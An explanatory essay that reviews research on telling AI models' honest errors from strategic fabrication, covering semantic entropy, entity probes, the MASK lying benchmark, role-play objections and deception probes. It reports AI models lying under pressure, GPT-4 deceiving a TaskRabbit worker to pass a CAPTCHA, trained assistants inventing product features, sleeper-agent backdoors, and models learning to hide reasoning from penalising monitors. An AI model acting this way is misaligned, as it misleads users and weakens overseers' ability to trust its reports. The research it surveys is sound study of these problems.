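The entropy of three answers with three different dates is ln 3, or 1.10. If nine of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The method needs no search, so it works even for facts that are not on the web.

A model that invents the same detail every time scores 0, just like a model that knows the answer. This can happen when the model has learned a popular misconception, or when a more familiar fact takes the place of a rare one, as when Elon Musk replaced Elon Ganor. Repeated errors are common. When Kalai and colleagues accepted an answer only if the model gave it twice, roughly a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors remained. If approval training taught a model to prefer one persuasive figure, repeated sampling would make that figure look more reliable.

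The opposite mistake can happen when a question has many right answers. A request for an example of a citrus fruit, for instance, can produce high entropy even though every answer is true. The problem is worse with long answers, because two good biographies of the same person may include different facts.

### Probes for invented entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model is still writing. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to score how likely each token is to belong to an invented entity. Entities suit this method because they have a clear start and end in the text, whereas a claim may be complete only at the end of a sentence.

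To get examples of real and invented entities for training the probes, Obeso and colleagues took the LongFact questions and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, references and accounts of court cases. They told the models to include as many specific details as possible, which led them to invent many. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented, so the training examples again did not distinguish missing evidence from disproof.

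A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81 per cent of the errors but also flagged 16 per cent of the entities the researchers had not altered.

The simpler version, a linear probe, takes the list of numbers that represents a token about 95 per cent of the way through the model's layers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself, called LoRA adapters, which can slightly change what the model writes.

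Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty, including a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. The table shows each method's AUC on Llama 3.3 70B, which is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen invented entity higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Test | Word-by-word uncertainty (better of two measures) | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
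|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's advantage was largest on long answers, where uncertainty measures did poorly. On a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the word-by-word measures beat the probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics.

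The probes' training data had no labels for mathematical errors, and solutions to math problems usually contain no names or dates to check. Obeso and colleagues therefore scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and tested whether wrong solutions scored higher than right ones. They usually did, which suggests that the probes respond to something more general than invented names. This could be the model's uncertainty, since semantic entropy also did fairly well on these problems. The probes don't test for lying, because their training labels record whether an entity checks out, not whether the model represented it as false.

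A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text by another, with an AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. But all the probes did worse on text by larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a large model's true statements. The probes also need training on long answers, because those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long text.

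An AUC of 0.90 is still too low for most uses. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of real entities, the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72 per cent of the invented ones in long answers. At these rates, if one entity in ten were invented, 100 entities would produce about 7 correct warnings and 9 false ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to make a model stop and say "I don't know" when a probe's score got too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing inventions also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

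The probes are particularly poor at detecting false connections between real things. In the vinegar answer, a good probe might flag Pellowe, 83 per cent and perhaps 1757. It may miss the false claims about the *Essay* and vinegar, because the *Essay* is a real book by Lind and vinegar was one of the treatments he tried.

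## Telling strategic fabrication from honest error

Looking up Josiah Pellowe shows that nobody of that name repeated Lind's trial, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the name. The model may have filled a gap by inventing a plausible surgeon, which is confabulation. Or it may have represented him as made up and named him anyway because he supported its argument, which is strategic fabrication.

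Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack the facts and complete the sentence the way such sentences usually end. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim serves. All three causes produce the same sentence, but better training signals and calibration should reduce the first two, while the third calls for limits on the model's objectives.

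### Three views of what counts as a lie

**The model must represent the claim as false.** *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard philosophical definition, in which a liar states something they believe to be false and intends the listener to accept it. The best argument for this view is that it separates honesty from accuracy. A model that learned the wrong year for Lind's trial and repeats it is honest, though inaccurate. A model that gives the correct year, 1747, when asked but writes 1757 to support a client's case is dishonest, yet it would score higher on tests of factual accuracy.

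The main objection is that nobody can observe a model's beliefs or intentions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot also only writes, so there may be no action to contradict its words. Smith and colleagues still think it useful to say that a model has a belief to the extent that this predicts its behaviour. Ren and colleagues take a similar view. A model that gives Paris as the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the capital.

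**It is enough that the listener's false belief reliably benefits the model.** This functional view comes from research on animal signals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's, if the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and if the action benefits the sender or could do so. Their argument is that researchers can test for such effects without settling whether a model has intentions. They propose three signs that separate deception from hallucination:

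- The false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the model grows.
- It recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time.
- It changes what the receiver believes and does, which a controlled experiment can measure.

An invented reference that happens to please one user would fail this test, but a habit of inventing references could pass it if training strengthened the habit because the references pleased users.

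The view may therefore count too much as deception. Smith and colleagues use the example of a stick insect, whose body misleads predators to its benefit although the insect does nothing to deceive them. The view also doesn't fully avoid the problem of belief, since its definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. If the model has no information about a fact, it is unclear what to compare the receiver's belief with.

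Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that a program designed to produce text that looks like a statement of fact, with no concern for whether it is one, is neither lying nor hallucinating when it gets something wrong. They apply Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to chatbots. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter need do neither, but must try to deceive us about "his enterprise", as Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which shows no concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

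This fits how pretraining works, since the same process produces true and false dates. But for that reason, the label "bullshit" can't separate true details from false ones. It would apply to both the correct ship and the invented surgeon in the vinegar answer. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, also questions whether Frankfurt's category, which he devised for human speech, should be applied to language models.

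There is also evidence that models aren't completely indifferent to the truth. Before training for customer satisfaction, the shopping assistants' claims followed their measured beliefs fairly closely, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features that make it decline questions about names it doesn't recognise. Liang and colleagues therefore treat indifference as a matter of degree. They call a false claim an honest mistake if it follows from the model's inaccurate belief, and a bullshit hallucination if the model makes it regardless of what it believes.

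The table applies the three views to made-up versions of the vinegar answer.

| How the answer arose | Belief view | Functional view | Bullshit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no record of a repeat trial and names Pellowe once, by chance | Error | Error | Bullshit |
| The model has no record, but approval training has taught it to add a named surgeon whenever it lacks evidence | Error | Deception, if raters' false beliefs reliably earn it reward | Bullshit |
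| The model gives "oranges and lemons" when asked neutrally, but "vinegar" when writing to win over a buyer of vinegar | Lie | Deception, if it reliably benefits | Bullshit |

The disagreement is sharpest in the second row, which is also the case that approval training seems most likely to produce.

### Comparing a claim with the neutral answer

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark around the belief view. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", the correct value (11.4 per cent), a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, and neutral questions about the same fact.

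The researchers give the model the pressure prompt, then ask the neutral question three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the value each reply commits to, and a program compares them. The replies below are invented examples.

| Neutral answers | Under pressure, in a press release | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|
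| 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | 4 | Accurate, but a lie |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Inaccurate, but honest |
| 9, 12, 15 | 4 | No belief, so not a lie |
| 11.4, 11.4, 11.4 | "Poverty remains a challenge" | Evasion, so not a lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. The ten they list by name lied on between 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 per cent (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so general progress does not seem to remove the problem.

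*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of prompt in the MASK benchmark. One, "Fabricated Statistics", tests whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data. Another tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced, as ChatGPT did when a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked whether a case was real. Ren and colleagues found that no single kind of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

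MASK's automatic verdicts are somewhat noisy. They agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4 per cent of the time on 150 examples. More important, MASK does not check whether a model intends to mislead, because that intention is built into the prompts. It also counts only explicit falsehoods, not omissions, so a model that misleads with true but selected facts would pass.

The test is least informative about the inventions that are probably most common. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so under MASK's rules it has no belief about the date and can't lie about it. But a model that states one of those dates without expressing doubt misrepresents how much it knows. Shi and colleagues treat false certainty as a form of deception separate from false claims about the world. To detect it, a test would have to ask the model neutrally how sure it is and compare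 that with the confidence of its answer.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that many apparent lies in benchmarks such as MASK may be role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and has reason to hide a breach. When the president asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are, and also describes its own ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest. But a model that treats the prompt as a writing exercise may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't lying to the audience.

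Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet each MASK prompt in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than a control set of prompts from actual users. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, without mentioning plausibility, what job the writer of each prompt probably had. It often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the control set.

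This casts more doubt on MASK's verdicts on single answers than on its overall results. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not treat a scenario as fictional until it is asked whether the scenario is plausible. They also note that Ren and colleagues present MASK as a measure of how often models lie, not as a set of labelled lies. Even if a model was role-playing, a statistic it invented can still mislead someone who receives it in a real press release.

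After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues tried to confirm their labels by asking it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role. Its reports of having lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases, excluding evasions. This shows that GPT-4o could distinguish its false statements from its true ones, but it doesn't rule out role-play, since an actor would also admit afterwards that the lines were false.

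A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. With MASK's prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt really changed the model's belief about itself, its false answers were honest errors. A contradiction between two conversations therefore shows a lie only if the model still holds the belief measured in the first conversation during the second.

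### Testing whether fabrication follows incentives

Researchers can test for strategic fabrication by varying how much invented details help the model reach a goal while holding everything else constant. A model that invents details to serve the goal should invent more of them when they help more. Honest errors should stay about as frequent, because they depend on what the model knows.

Liang and colleagues found that commercial models made more unverified claims when they had to serve both a user and an institution. On the functional view, this increase is a sign of deception. But a prompt that describes a company's interests can also work as an instruction to promote the company, and a model may follow it without calculating anything about the user.

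Training creates another difficulty, because it can link false claims to rewards without giving the model any picture of the listener. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals:

- **Passive deception**, such as the stick insect's camouflage, needs no response to circumstances.
- **Conditioned deception** is a reflex or a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes.
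- **Tactical deception** depends on the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because the opponent may fold.

One way to tell strategic fabrication from honest error is to vary what the user can check. If a model invents quotations for users who have no access to the source, but not for users who have it open, that would suggest it takes the user into account. If it invents them equally often for both, habit or ignorance is the simpler explanation.

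Even if a model answers more carefully after a phrase such as "I have the document here," the reason might simply be that training texts with that phrase contain fewer errors. Researchers would need to test several versions of the cue, including some that mention the document but leave the user unable to read it.

### Looking for a purpose in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and those steps sometimes include a purpose. If a model writes that no source exists and that it will make one up so that the answer looks complete, that is strong evidence of strategic fabrication. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such statements generally unambiguous and sound for current models.

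A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it states no intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that written reasoning doesn't always match what led to the answer, and that labelling answers by it would mark every unstated deception as honest. They expect this to matter less for complicated schemes, because today's models struggle to carry out a complex plan without writing it down. Inventing a surname needs no plan, so fabricated specifics are the kind of deception a model could most easily leave out of its reasoning. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, which researchers could establish only by analysing the model's internal features.

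Asking for reasoning can also change the behaviour being tested. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before replying, unverified claims rose by 16.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to reason in less revealing words and keep behaving the same way.

A model's stated purpose can also be misleading. In one test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that this was deception, because a model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't have announced it. They think Gemma was more likely refusing while still following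 the instruction to give one letter.

### Probes for deception

A probe of a model's activations might distinguish strategic fabrication from honest error when the model's words don't. If a probe for falsehood responds strongly when the model asserts something, the model may represent the claim as false. If the activations look the same as they do for claims the model gets right, an honest error is more likely. Shi and colleagues expect strategic deception to also involve a representation of what the listener believes and of the advantage in misleading them.

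Wen and colleagues tried this on models they had trained with RLHF. They began with a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had developed for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The method builds its detector from a pair of very short exchanges that ask whether the model is a helpful AI, one answered "no" and the other "yes". It subtracts the internal activations for one answer from those for the other, and the difference gives a direction to look for in other text. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.3 per cent for finding the sleeper agent's flawed programs. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for entity probes, so guessing would give 50 per cent.)

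Wen and colleagues replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings, and kept the best score. Their version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF model it was not much better than guessing. They conclude that a method that detects deliberately induced deception may fail on deception that arises on its own.

Their result has at least two other explanations. The RLHF model may not have represented its wrong answers as wrong, so the probe had nothing to detect. Alternatively, the probe may never have measured deception. Smith and colleagues cite the sleeper agent work as evidence that the model was carrying out a conditioned reflex, so the probe's near-perfect score may show only that the trigger was easy to detect in the model's activations. A probe's success or failure therefore doesn't establish whether an error was honest or a lie.

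The best way to check a probe would be to run it on cases where researchers already know what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues considered creating such cases by training a model on invented documents that treat a chosen belief as fact. They found that researchers would still have to test whether the model had adopted the belief, and studies show that models sometimes don't, especially when the belief is implausible.

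Probes for deception also depend on the assumption, which may be false, that different acts of deception share some internal mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program's tendency to attack by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may have no component for it and may find each move by a fresh search. A model might likewise produce false references and false statistics through unrelated mechanisms. Obeso and colleagues' entity probes don't settle the question, because they may detect only uncertainty, which also accompanies honest errors.

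### Figures in developers' reports

Readers can easily infer more about a model's intentions from published figures than the figures measure. The hallucination rates in o3's system card, for example, count a wrong answer the same whether or not the model internally represented it as wrong. Ren and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 2023 model card from Anthropic, which described its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information". A model can score better on such tests by learning more facts, without becoming more honest.

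OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes a clearer case of a model knowingly inventing a detail. To get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots), the model told the worker that it had a visual impairment. Shi and colleagues list this as strategic deception because the false detail served an identifiable goal. But as Ren and colleagues say of such anecdotes, a single case can't show how often this happens.

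Calculating how often a model knowingly fabricates requires measuring what it represents as true, as well as counting its false claims. MASK measures what the model represents as true, and xAI uses it in its risk management framework, according to Smith and colleagues. The doubts about role-play therefore also apply to xAI's figures.

### Applying the tests to the two experiments

In the QuALITY experiment, the policy received only about the first tenth of each text, so when it wrote a quotation that was not in that part, it could not tell whether the quotation appeared later. It would probably have answered neutral questions about the story inconsistently, which MASK would label as no belief. On the belief view, then, most of its invented evidence was not a lie about the story.

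The policy could still have misrepresented its own position, because it marked words as quotations from a text when it had no such words in front of it. It is unknown whether anything inside the model registered that difference, and the original probe test doesn't settle the question.

The answer is less definite on the functional view. Reward rose with persuasive arguments, raters' judgments changed, and the behaviour persisted across questions, which all resemble the signs that *AI Deception* lists. But nobody knows whether fabrication itself became more frequent as it brought more reward. "Bullshit" describes this situation well, since the policy had to argue for an answer that it mostly had no way to check.

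The shopping assistant differs because its prompt sometimes stated that the product lacked the feature. Liang and colleagues measured how strongly the assistant's claims depended on this information with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 during training. Claims also rose most where the model's belief, which was measured crudely, was low. This is the kind of contradiction that matters on the belief view. Guesses about features that the list left unspecified are harder to classify, because they contradict nothing in the prompt.

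The contradictions don't show that the assistant planned to mislead anyone. Training may have given it a habit of saying yes to whatever feature the customer named. Liang and colleagues analysed the models' written replies, which can't rule this out, and did not test the models with a probe for deception. It would help to give some customers the same feature list as the assistant and tell the assistant that they have it. A model acting only from habit would keep claiming that the product had the feature, whereas a model that took account of what customers could check would stop.
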